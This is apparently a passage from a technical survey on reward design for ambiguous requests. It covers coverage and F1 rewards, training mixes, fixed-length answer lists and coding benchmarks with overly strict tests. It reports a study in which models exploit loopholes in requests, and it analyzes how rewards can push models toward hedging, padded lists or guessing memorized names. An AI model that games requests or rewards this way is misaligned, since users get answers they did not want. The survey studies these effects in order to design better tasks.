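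The results of a version about tax law are harder to interpret. Many models chose the grouping with the lower tax, but they often also judged that the government would prefer it, so the task may not have posed a conflict for them. The third experiment used 36 short stories, such as one in which somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer and the worker can use a loophole by adding a single sheet. The models that had given away one object also tended to choose the loophole in these stories. Models' choices did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss, a coworker or a subordinate.

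These experiments show an ability that an any-correct reward could bring out. A grader that accepted both "one ring" and "several rings" would give full reward to a model that exploited the loophole. But the models got their conflicting goal from a prompt, and Choi and colleagues didn't train any model under such a reward. Many models also didn't exploit the loophole. The Qwen models, the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave away more than one object.

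### From long answers to labelled lists

Requiring a response to cover every reading removes the advantage of choosing a convenient one. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), an early dataset built on this idea, contains paragraph-length answers that crowdworkers wrote to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Each answer had to contain the short answer to every reading and explain why there was more than one. For example, an answer about who ruled France in 1830 would need to name both men and explain that a revolution that year replaced one with the other.

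The human-written paragraphs in ASQA average about 65 words. To keep them readable, Stelmakh and colleagues removed 417 questions with more than six readings; AmbigQA lists as many as 46 for a single question. They score a model's paragraph partly on how closely it resembles the human-written ones and partly on whether it contains the information needed to answer the question under each reading. Every question in ASQA is ambiguous, so a model trained on it alone gets no examples of questions for which one answer is enough.

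*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) replaces the paragraph with a list of up to five readings, each paired with its answer. The paper argues that paragraph answers are wordy, often leave unclear which reading each part belongs to, and are hard for another program to use. Some answers can't be combined into a paragraph. If a user asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs its own query.

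Their method, IntentRL, trains a model with reinforcement learning and needs only the reference answers, not reference interpretations. For each answer $i$ in the response and each reference answer $j$, the grader computes a similarity $S_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For database queries, this is 1 if running the two queries gives the same result and 0 otherwise. For ordinary questions, it is a measure of shared words. The grader then pairs the model's answers with reference answers, using each at most once, and keeps the pairing $M^*$ with the highest total similarity:

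$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} S_{ij}$$

If a response to the Louisville question contains "two", "2 titles" and "none", the first two answers both match the men's record. Only one of them can be paired with that record, so rewording an answer earns no extra credit.

The reward depends on whether the dataset has several answers for the request or only one:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)\in M^*} S_{ij} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)\in M^*} S_{ij}$$

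The reward is coverage on ambiguous requests, where extra wrong answers don't lower it, and precision on clear requests, where giving two answers when one would do halves it. The model isn't told which formula applies and has to judge from the request.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, separately on two datasets. Abg-CoQA consists of conversations about text passages. In one, the user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia and then asks "What other state ruled it?", which could refer to the state before Bohemia, the one after it or a later one. Ambrosia consists of requests to write database queries in SQL. Saparina and Lapata used a third dataset, AmbiQT, which also concerns SQL, only to test the model trained on Ambrosia.

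They compared IntentRL with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers and with prompts that asked untrained models to list interpretations. On ambiguous questions, the percentages were as follows, where "all readings" is the share of questions for which a response contained every correct answer:

| Dataset | System | Coverage | Precision | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Prompting, same 4B model | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
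| | Prompting, 235B model (better of two variants) | 66.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 |
| | IntentRL | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 |
| Ambrosia | Prompting, same 4B model | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 |
| | Prompting, 235B model (better of two variants) | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 |
| | IntentRL | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 |
| AmbiQT | Prompting, same 4B model | 20.5 | 27.2 | 9.3 |
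| | Prompting, 235B model (better of two variants) | 60.5 | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 32.9 | 51.4 | 9.1 |
| | IntentRL | 66.9 | 58.2 | 49.1 |

IntentRL found the most readings on all three datasets and scored higher than a model trained to ask clarifying questions. Its advantage over the much larger prompted model was smallest on the datasets where prompting already worked fairly well. On Ambrosia, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting found every reading for only 16.0% of the questions. IntentRL's lead there probably comes partly from learning what Ambrosia counts as a reading and what form its queries should take, which the prompted models had no chance to learn. AmbiQT is a fairer comparison in this respect, and there the lead over the 235B model shrinks to 11 points. Fine-tuning transferred less well. On AmbiQT, the fine-tuned model had higher coverage and precision than the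 untrained 4B model, but it found every reading for about the same share of questions (9.1% compared with 9.3%).

Sampling the untrained model repeatedly doesn't recover the missing readings. Saparina and Lapata sampled ten answers to each question, using a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. Together, the ten answers contained every reading for 18.7% of the ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions and for none of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions. The model mostly repeated the same reading.

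The reward checks only the answers, so a model could attach a meaningless interpretation to a correct answer. To test for this, three annotators judged each of 172 pairs of interpretation and answer from the trained models, and found that the interpretation supported the answer in about nine out of ten. They did not judge whether a user might plausibly have meant that interpretation.

Writing out the interpretations made little difference to coverage. On Abg-CoQA, a version of IntentRL trained to give only answers covered 78.9% of the correct answers, compared with 78.1% for the version that also wrote interpretations. But the answer-only version had lower precision, at 45.5% compared with 53.5% on ambiguous questions and 35.0% compared with 40.7% on clear ones. On Ambrosia, the two versions had about the same precision.

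Both main datasets supply a passage or a database that contains the answers. Without such a source, coverage also depends on which facts the model learned in training. On AmbigQA, where the model had to answer from memory, IntentRL scored only 13.6 F1 on ambiguous questions, compared with 11.2 for fine-tuning and 6.3 for prompting. A model that recognises both Louisville teams but can't recall the women's record gets the same coverage as one that misses the women's team entirely, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

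### How the training mix sets the length of the list

Most questions in these datasets are clear. Abg-CoQA has 741 ambiguous training questions and 5,727 clear ones, and Ambrosia has 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear ones. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until the model saw three of them for every clear one. This ratio strongly affects what the model learns from the reward.

Consider a model that can't tell the two types apart but always knows the answers. Assume that each ambiguous question has two readings. Giving two answers earns 1 on an ambiguous question and 0.5 on a clear one. Giving one answer earns 0.5 on an ambiguous question and 1 on a clear one. In the 3:1 mix, the averages are

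$$\text{two answers: } 0.75 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 0.5 = 0.875$$

$$\text{one answer: } 0.75 \cdot 0.5 + 0.25 \cdot 1 = 0.625$$

The model should therefore always list more than one answer. Even giving five answers every time, three of them useless, earns 0.80. If the second answer has only probability $c$ of being right on ambiguous questions, giving two answers earns 0.5 + 0.375$c$, which beats a single answer when $c$ exceeds one third, the same threshold as under F1.

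With the original proportions of ambiguous and clear questions, the reward instead favors always giving one answer, which would average 0.94 on Abg-CoQA and 0.85 on Ambrosia, compared with 0.56 and 0.65 for always giving two. The two strategies break even when ambiguous and clear questions are equally common. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, doesn't change the break-even point, because the rewards for one answer and two answers differ by 0.5 on both types of question. Grading every question by F1 wouldn't change it either. In the 3:1 mix, always giving two answers would average 0.92 under F1, compared with 0.75 for always giving one.

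A real model can partly tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, but repeating the ambiguous questions raises how sure it has to be before it gives a single answer. On Abg-CoQA, the repetition multiplies the odds that a question is ambiguous by about 23. If the model learns to maximise its reward, it will list whenever a question has more than about a 4% chance of being ambiguous in the original proportions. On Ambrosia, which has more ambiguous questions to begin with, the odds rise about sevenfold and the threshold is about 13%. We should therefore expect more over-listing on Abg-CoQA.

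Precision on clear questions falls when a model over-lists, but it also rises when the model gets more answers right, so it can't show by itself whether training reduced over-listing. On Abg-CoQA, precision was 40.6% under prompting and 40.7% after training, while on Ambrosia it rose from 18.8% to 74.7%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that training left over-listing unchanged on Abg-CoQA and reduced it on Ambrosia. Dividing precision by coverage, which on clear questions is the share of questions answered correctly somewhere in the response, roughly separates the two effects. The result estimates how much of a successful response the correct answer takes up. It is 1 if the model gives only that answer and about 0.5 if it adds one wrong answer.

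Saparina and Lapata also trained a model on each dataset without repeating any questions, which provides the comparison that the before-and-after figures lack:

| Dataset | Model | All readings, ambiguous | Coverage, clear | Precision, clear | Precision ÷ coverage, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Before training | 45.5 | 77.7 | 40.6 | 0.52 |
| | Trained at 3:1 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 40.7 | 0.45 |
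| | Trained at original proportions | 15.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 1.00 |
| Ambrosia | Before training | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 0.85 |
| | Trained at 3:1 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 | 0.84 |
| | Trained at original proportions | 9.2 | 84.5 | 81.7 | 0.97 |

On Ambrosia, the ratio hardly changed between the untrained model and the one trained at 3:1. The large rise in precision came mostly from the model writing correct queries, so we can infer little from it about whether the model learned to stop at one answer. On Abg-CoQA, the ratio fell slightly, so the model's lists of answers to clear questions may even have grown a little longer.

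As the arithmetic predicts, the models trained at the original proportions gave a single answer to nearly every clear question and rarely found all the readings of an ambiguous one. The untrained model already listed too many answers on Abg-CoQA under this prompt, so the 3:1 mix didn't cause the over-listing. Training with the same reward removed it at the original proportions but not at 3:1. Reaching 3:1 by discarding clear questions instead of repeating ambiguous ones gave a similarly low precision of 37.4%, which suggests that the ratio matters more than the method of reaching it.

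Compared with the original proportions, the mix lowered precision on clear questions by 7 points on Ambrosia and by 41 on Abg-CoQA. The different thresholds may explain part of this difference. Saparina and Lapata suggest the reward as a cause, because running a query gives a more reliable score than counting shared words.

They also defend over-listing, arguing that when safety is at stake, showing a user an unnecessary reading is better than silently committing to a wrong one. This argument is persuasive for a request to delete files, where acting on the wrong reading could do serious damage. It is weaker for questions about a passage, because nearly nine in ten of the test questions are clear and most users would have to look through answers to something they didn't ask.

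Coverage also lets the model pad its list once it treats a request as ambiguous. For the request about horror films and thrillers, the trained model gave the maximum of five interpretations, but four of them meant the same thing and differed only in how the SQL was written. Running the queries and merging those with identical results would remove such repeats for the user. If the designer wants the model itself to stop producing them, using F1 as the reward on ambiguous questions would at least penalize each repeat.

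### Always giving the same number of answers

Another way to prevent lists from growing is to fix their length. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give exactly $K$ answers, usually three, to every question. The reward is the number of answers that belong to the correct set, but the response earns nothing if any two answers are the same. When a question has only one correct answer, this amounts to any-correct applied to $K$ different attempts.

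When the list has a fixed length, the model has to fill every slot, so an extra wrong answer can't lower the score. The model therefore learns which answers to include but gets no practice in deciding whether to give a list.

Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three tasks with limited ambiguity in the requests. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and names possible diagnoses, several of which count as correct. In a modified version of HotPotQA, each question has one correct answer, but the model's text lacks some of the information needed to find it. MBPP consists of clear programming tasks that different programs can solve.

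They compared the result with a model trained to give one answer. They sampled that model three times, and in a separate test prompted it to give three answers at once:

| Task | Model | Correct answers, score | First answer right | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One-answer training, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | One-answer training, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
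| | Three-answer training | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotPotQA, modified | One-answer training, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | One-answer training, prompted for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| | Three-answer training | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP | One-answer training, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | One-answer training, prompted for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Three-answer training | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

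The scores for correct answers are comparable only within a task. Puri and colleagues define the score as a share of the three answers, but the score on MBPP exceeds 1, which is impossible for a share. Within each task, three-answer training gave the highest score and used the fewest tokens, because the model reasons once instead of three times. When they collected 30 answers from each model, the model trained on sets of answers also produced about twice as many different answers, eight on average compared with four.

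On the medical task, the first answer was right 42% of the time instead of 50%, which is worse for users who read only that answer. The reward counts correct answers in any order, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first. However, the one-answer model also fell to 42% when prompted for three answers, so the drop seems to come from the three-answer format rather than the new reward.

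Requiring a fixed number of answers forces the model to add more even when it has run out of good ones. On a set of 5,000 questions, 78% of diagnoses were correct when each response contained two, and 62% were correct when each contained five. The number of correct diagnoses per response still rose from about 1.6 to 3.1, because these patients often have many acceptable diagnoses. The Louisville question has only two readings, so with $K$ set to three, at least one answer would be wrong or irrelevant.

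Programs that are nearly identical can also pass the rule against duplicates. In a published MBPP example, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate values they store. They count as different because the check compares the structure of the code. IntentRL's repeated SQL queries are similar, but here the repeats count toward the reward because each program is correct.

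Puri and colleagues also train a version that attaches a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1 to each answer. The reward subtracts the average squared error of these confidences:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}]\right)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ correct}]$ is 1 if answer $a_i$ is in the correct set and 0 otherwise. On the medical task, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over whole sets of answers, from 0.13 to 0.02. On the modified HotPotQA, it reduced the gap only from 0.47 to 0.44. On that task, the model tended to make its confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its sets contained the correct answer.

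A model that knows both Louisville records should assign confidences close to 1 to both "two" and "none", because both are in the correct set. A user might misread those numbers as meaning that the two readings are equally common. To train the model to report that 70% of people mean the men's team, the designer would have to draw a hidden intent for each episode and score the confidences against it.

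## Deciding which construction a request needs

After listing the readings of an ambiguous request, a designer has to choose between drawing one as the hidden intent and marking several as correct. The choice depends on how the person who typed the request would react to a good answer based on a reading they didn't have in mind. A designer can rarely make this choice from the wording of the request alone.

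### Four tests

The choice depends first on whether the user would be content with any of the readings. Someone who meant Louisville's women's team and gets the answer "two" is misinformed, so that request needs a hidden intent. Suppose instead that a user wants a birthday poem and would like either a funny or a tender one. If the designer makes "tender" the hidden intent, the grader penalizes a funny poem the user would have liked, so this request needs several correct readings. Some users want more than one reading answered. A person who types "moving to Berlin" may want to know about flats, registration and health insurance, so a reward for coverage suits that request best.

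The choice depends partly on whether one response can satisfy more than one reading. A response can give both Louisville records, but an agent can't both delete a folder and keep it. When the readings exclude one another, a coverage reward gives every choice the same score, because each response covers only one reading. Even then, the task may not need a hidden intent. A user who asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday can have only one booking but may be happy with any of five restaurants, in which case any of the five should earn the full reward.

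If nearly all users mean the same thing by a request, the designer can treat it as clear and keep one reference answer, or sample hidden intents as often as real users have them. With the earlier penalty of 0.1 per question, guessing is better than asking when more than 90% of users share a reading.

The choice depends partly on whether there are few enough readings to list. Stelmakh and colleagues stopped at six readings, Saparina and Lapata at five. With 40 readings, a coverage reward would train the model to write answers too long for people to want to read. A hidden-intent episode works better for long lists, because one question ("Which year?") can rule out most readings at once. Nobody could list every reading of the birthday poem request, so instead of reference answers the grader needs criteria, such as whether the text is a poem and suits a sister.

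Applied to five requests, the tests give the following results. The entries are judgements about typical users, and a different setting could change them.

| Request | Content with any reading? | Can one response serve several? | Does one dominate? | Few enough to list? | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When did the first *Harry Potter* film come out?" | No | Yes | Yes, the cinema release | Yes | One reference answer, or a hidden intent drawn at realistic odds |
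| "Show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million" (as SQL) | No | Yes, if a person reads the results | Unclear | Yes, two | Hidden intent |
| "Delete the old backups" | No | No | Unclear | Usually | Hidden intent, with a user who can reply |
| "Moving to Berlin" | Wants several | Yes | No | Yes, once grouped by topic | Several readings, graded on coverage |
| "Write a birthday poem for my sister" | Mostly | Yes, but one is enough | No | No | Several readings, where any good poem earns the full reward |

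The SQL request is a borderline case. The user wants the budget condition to apply either to both genres or only to thrillers, yet Saparina and Lapata grade answers to such requests on whether they cover every reading. That works as an approximation when a person can choose between two labelled tables. If a program feeds the result straight into a chart, nobody can choose, so the designer should draw one scope as the hidden intent and let the model ask about it.

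Listing doesn't work for the backups, even as an approximation. Suppose "old" could mean more than a month old or made on the previous laptop. An agent that acts on both readings deletes every backup that fits either description. That is more than a user with either meaning in mind wanted, and the deletion may be impossible to undo.

The poem shows that one request can need both constructions. The user would accept several tones, but the sister has one name, and a poem that invents another would be useless. The designer therefore has to apply the tests to each open detail rather than to the whole request. For the poem, the designer would accept any of those tones and give the simulated user a name to supply if the model asks.

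### Ambiguous and faceted queries

Web search evaluators drew a similar distinction long before chat models. The 2009 Web Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divided the queries in its test of diverse search results into ambiguous and faceted ones. An ambiguous query had several distinct meanings, and the organisers assumed that a user who wanted one had no interest in the others. A faceted query was underspecified, but a user interested in one aspect of the topic might also want others. By these definitions, the Louisville question is ambiguous and "moving to Berlin" is faceted.

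A search engine can handle both types in much the same way, by returning a page of mixed results from which users take what they need. The distinction matters more when a language model can also ask a question. A user with one team in mind can easily answer "The men's team or the women's?", but a user who wants to know about flats, registration and insurance can only reply "all of them" when asked to choose, which wastes a turn. Turning a faceted request into a hidden-intent episode hides this problem, because the simulated user always has a single aspect to name.

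### What annotator disagreement leaves open

A designer can't determine which construction a request needs just by checking whether several annotators answer it differently. Suppose that five people answer the Louisville question, three with "two" and two with "none". The designer learns that the request has at least two readings, but not whether each person wanted one team's record or would have accepted either. Answers can also differ when annotators share a reading. An annotator who counts the 2013 title would write "three" while thinking of the same team as the annotators who wrote "two".

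The same list of answers can therefore be used to build a task with one hidden intent or several correct readings. Zhang, Knox and Choi did the first with AmbigQA's lists, by treating each answer as the one a different user wanted.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) converts three more datasets into hidden intents to build RegretBench, a benchmark that measures when models ask questions and what they ask about. One dataset links an ambiguous name to documents about the different things it can refer to. Another lists answers that hold under different conditions, and the third contains product searches with several candidate products. Each document, condition or product becomes an intent. All intents of a request are equally likely, and the model's final choice gets credit only if it matches the hidden intent.

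Before converting a record, Ta and colleagues check that the ambiguity is visible in the question, that the candidates are clearly distinct, that none overwhelmingly dominates and that clarification would change the final answer. These checks cover most of what a designer needs to know, but not whether the user would be content with any of the candidates. That omission is harmless when the candidates are two people who share a name, but it matters for the 377 product searches, where all the candidates are results for the same request. In one of the shopping tasks in Drift-Bench++, 14 different purchases satisfied the user. Drawing one of them as the hidden intent would give the other 13 a score of 0. Some shoppers do want one particular product, but a designer can't tell from the list of products which shoppers those are.

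A designer could collect the missing information directly by showing annotators one another's answers to a request and asking them to mark those that would have done just as well as their own. The request needs several correct readings if most annotators would accept several answers, and a hidden intent if most would accept only their own.

### One reference answer and nobody to ask

Many datasets store one reference answer for each question and count every other answer as wrong. This works for clear questions, but when a question has several correct answers, it creates a hidden-intent episode in which the annotator's choice is the intent and the model has no user to ask about it.

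In *A²Search*, Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is and tried to repair it. They took 49,938 training questions from Natural Questions (the source of AmbigQA's questions) and from MuSiQue and 2Wiki, whose questions require chaining several facts. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love?" The performer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label. The reference answer is Warner Music Group, but evidence also supports Sony Music Entertainment.

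Their search for alternative answers has four steps:

1. Sampling: five existing models that can search Wikipedia each answered every question 16 times, which produced about 3.99 million attempts.
2. Filtering: a language model removed answers that meant the same as the reference. If one of the five models never found the reference answer in its 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues dropped all of that model's answers to the question, on the assumption that it couldn't solve it. They also removed exact duplicates, which left 208,829 attempts.
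3. Verification: four other models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, judged whether the evidence in each attempt supported its answer. An answer needed three votes out of four, and 19,529 attempts passed. When people checked 100 of the accepted answers, they agreed with 96% of them.
4. Grouping: one of the verifying models merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "five" and "5".

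The search found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions overall, with rates of 27.6% for MuSiQue, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2Wiki.

The filtering step probably misses some of the worst cases. It removes every attempt at a question if none of the five models ever reached the reference answer, which happened for 13.2% of the questions. Many of these were no doubt too hard, but the filter cannot distinguish them from questions whose reference answers reflect an annotator's strange reading.

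The 19.0% also includes requests that need different constructions. One question is where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died. The reference answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which was in Constantinople. A typical user would accept either, so any-correct would be a reasonable reward. A user asking about Crowell's labels might have one recording in mind or might want every label. The verifiers judged only whether the evidence supported an answer, so their votes can't separate these cases.

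Zhang and colleagues added the alternatives to the reference set and trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. Their reward uses answer-level F1:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the response has the wrong format} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the format is right but no answer is correct} \\ 1 - 0.4\,(1-\text{F1}) & \text{if at least one answer is correct} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model answers Warner in half of its attempts at the Crowell question and Sony in the other half. If Warner is the only reference answer, GRPO with the usual division by the standard deviation gives each Warner answer an advantage of +1 and each Sony answer an advantage of −1, although the evidence supports both. If both are in the reference set, an answer with either one alone gets a reward of 0.87 and an answer with both gets 1, so training favours listing both.

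The large step from 0.1 to at least 0.6 also encourages hedging on clear questions. When a model is unsure which of two answers is the only correct one, adding the less likely answer raises its expected score under plain F1 if that answer is more than half as likely as the other. Under this reward, the threshold drops to about 17%, because a list of both answers still scores 0.87. The trained 7-billion-parameter model gave 1.51 answers per question in the tests, while the training set had at most 1.39 reference answers per question. Those are different sets of questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence that some of the model's lists contain hedges rather than readings.

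The main test used four datasets of questions that require several facts, with an exact match needed for each answer. The averages below compare A²Search with ReSearch, an existing model trained to search, and with SinSearch, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the same questions as A²Search but with only the original reference answers:

| Model | F1, one attempt | F1, three attempts pooled |
|---|---|---|
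| A²Search, 7B | 48.4 | not reported |
| ReSearch, 32B | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| SinSearch, 7B | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| ReSearch, 7B | 39.3 | 42.1 |

With one attempt each, A²Search beat ReSearch-32B, a model more than four times its size. A²Search led on three of the four datasets, but on the smallest, which has 125 questions, it scored 51.7 and ReSearch-32B scored 59.2. ReSearch-32B also scored slightly higher when it could pool three attempts.

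SinSearch is a better comparison for judging what the alternative answers contributed. A²Search scores about 9 points higher than ReSearch-7B, but SinSearch already accounts for 5 of these. That leaves 4 for the new training signal and the permission to list answers, whose effects the experiment can't separate. Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the difference, since sampling SinSearch three times recovered less than half of it.

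These scores may understate the benefit, because the four test datasets have only one reference answer per question. If A²Search gives that answer together with a valid alternative, it scores 0.67 instead of 1. The same verification method found alternatives for 19.7% of the MuSiQue test questions. On AmbigQA, where the test accepts several answers, A²Search scored 48.1, SinSearch 44.6 and a model trained on AmbigQA 47.5. Zhang and colleagues point out that A²Search had no AmbigQA data in training. It did train on 15,000 questions from Natural Questions, though, so AmbigQA wasn't entirely different from its training data.

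### Coding tests that require an unstated name

Somebody who reports a bug wants it fixed and seldom cares what the new function is called. By the first of the four tests, a patch that fixes the bug should earn the full reward whatever sensible name it gives the function. But many coding benchmarks take their tasks from software projects and grade a model's patch with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The model never sees those tests, so if they call the new function by name, the model has to guess that name.

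SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. For example, one task asks for type hint support in a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request. A patch that uses another name fails at the import, before any test checks its behavior.

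That 35.5% comes to 49 tasks, or about a tenth of the full benchmark. The higher percentage shouldn't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and overly strict tests are one cause of such failures. The audit's headline figure of 59.4% includes other faults. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for functions that the request doesn't mention, so a model that fails them was missing requirements rather than choosing a different reading.

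OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and that engineers found 249 broken (34.1%) in a separate review. These totals combine four faults. One is tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass, which was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other three faults together account for between 23 and 25% of tasks, so overly strict tests can be the main fault in at most about a quarter of them.

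The true share is lower, because the remainder also includes requests that omit requirements and requests that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task in which the request specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so the test contradicts the request rather than checking an unstated detail. According to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, overly strict tests were the most common of the four faults. Faros, which sells a competing way to score code, also examined 152 patches that had failed SWE-bench Pro's tests but scored highly under its own method, and classed 23% of them as valid solutions with a different design. A language model did the classifying, so the figure is only a rough guide.

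Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Pro without labels for the individual tasks. Developers who want to remove the broken tasks therefore have to find them again themselves.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) gives a more direct count from another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Ding built a program that checks every scored test for names, file paths and exact texts that the request doesn't state. Of 98 milestones, 25 had a test that depended on an unstated name or path that a programmer couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Some of this gap could arise because difficult code contains more hidden names, so Ding also tested the effect of withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution. The tests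 no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Removing the affected tests didn't change the ranking of the agents much, although those tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names.

### What such grading would teach a model

If a developer used these tests as a training reward, the model would earn more by predicting the original developers' choices. Suppose it writes 16 working patches for the type-hint task and only one names its function `get_annotation`. That patch scores 1 and the other 15 score 0. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as it usually does, the matching patch gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets -0.26, the same as a patch that fixed nothing. Asking a question earns nothing because nobody replies, and a note explaining which name the model chose earns nothing either. The closest the model could come to listing several readings would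 be to define the same function under ten different names, which might pass the tests but would make the code harder to maintain.

A model can improve its guesses by following the naming habits in the surrounding code, which real users would appreciate, or by recalling the published fix, which doesn't help with code that nobody has written yet. OpenAI found signs of recall in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and dated it to Django 4.1 or 4.2, and it had in fact appeared in 4.1.

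The scores on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that models pass some faulty tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks reached 80.3%. Even if that model passed every sound task and every task whose tests check too little, at least about 4 or 5% of the benchmark must be tasks it passed despite tests that were too strict or requests that were incomplete or misleading. The model may have remembered the fixes or followed the project's conventions, or reviewers may have judged some tests too harshly.

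All of this evidence concerns the scores of finished models. Neither OpenAI nor Ding trained a model on such tests to see whether it became more inclined to guess. Zhang and colleagues did train SinSearch on single reference answers, but they measured how many answers it got right, not how it treated open choices. A designer could test the effect directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks and adding the required names to the requests for only one copy. On new tasks, the designer could count how often each copy reproduces the original project's names and how often it asks about an open choice when a user is available.

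Designers can repair their tasks without waiting for that experiment. Across four more benchmarks, Ding found hidden details in a third or more of the tasks when the requests came from release notes or from summaries by a language model, but in almost none when the benchmark's builders had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. If the user doesn't care about a function's name, the designer can rewrite the test to check only what the code does, or put the name in the request. If other code already calls the function by a particular name, the user does care, and the episode needs a simulated user who can supply that name when the model asks.

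## Choosing between guessing, asking and listing

Asking isn't necessarily the best response when the user's intent is hidden. In Berant and colleagues' episodes, a list can earn full accuracy because the simulated user knows the intended reading and picks out the matching part. In an example from the simulated user's prompt, the model lists separate dates for the first *Harry Potter* book in the UK, the same book in the US and the film, and a user who had the UK book in mind returns "1997".

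Lists would score badly if the user did not first pick an answer from them. For example, if the question is about the women's team, the reference answer is "none". The response "The men's team has won two titles, and the women's team has none" has 13 words, and only one of them matches. Grading the whole sentence would therefore give a word-level F1 score of 14 out of 100. When the user picks "none" from the list before grading, the score is 100.

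The user can pick from a list only if it shows which answer belongs to which reading. "Two or none" contains both records but doesn't help someone who wants to know about the women's team. The simulated user picks without effort, but a person has to read the list, perhaps on a small screen, or hear it while driving. A designer who wants the reward to reflect that effort has to penalize length.

### A price for each question and each word

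Berant and colleagues define the reward for a conversation as

$$R = \text{acc} - \alpha \cdot n_{\text{questions}} - \beta \cdot n_{\text{words}}$$

where acc is the accuracy of the user's final answer, from 0 to 100, and $n_{\text{words}}$ is the number of words in the model's final answer. The price of a question is α and the price of a word is β. Words in a clarifying question are free, so the reward gives the model no reason to keep its questions short.

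Suppose that 70% of the people who ask the Louisville question mean the men's team, and that the model knows both records. "They have two" takes 3 words and the list above takes 13. Guessing gives the right answer to 70% of users, while asking and listing give it to everyone. At α = 20 and β = 0.1, guessing earns 70 − 0.3, asking earns 100 − 20 − 0.3 and listing earns 100 − 1.3. The table adds two other pairs of prices:

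| Price per question (α) | Price per word (β) | Guessing | Asking | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 69.7 | 79.7 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 55 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 90.9 |

The list is 10 words longer than the short answer, so listing beats asking when 10β is less than α. With α at 20, they score the same at β = 2. Asking beats guessing when α is less than 30, because a guess of the men's team is wrong for the 30% of users who meant the women's team. If 85% of users meant the men's team, that guess would be wrong for only 15%. At α = 20 and β = 5, guessing would then score 70, asking 65 and listing 35.

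A designer can therefore get any of the three responses from the same request and hidden intent by changing α and β. Berant and colleagues use this to train a single model for many situations. They put both values in the model's prompt so that it can learn to ask when questions carry a small penalty and to list when extra words do.

### When the model may not know the answer

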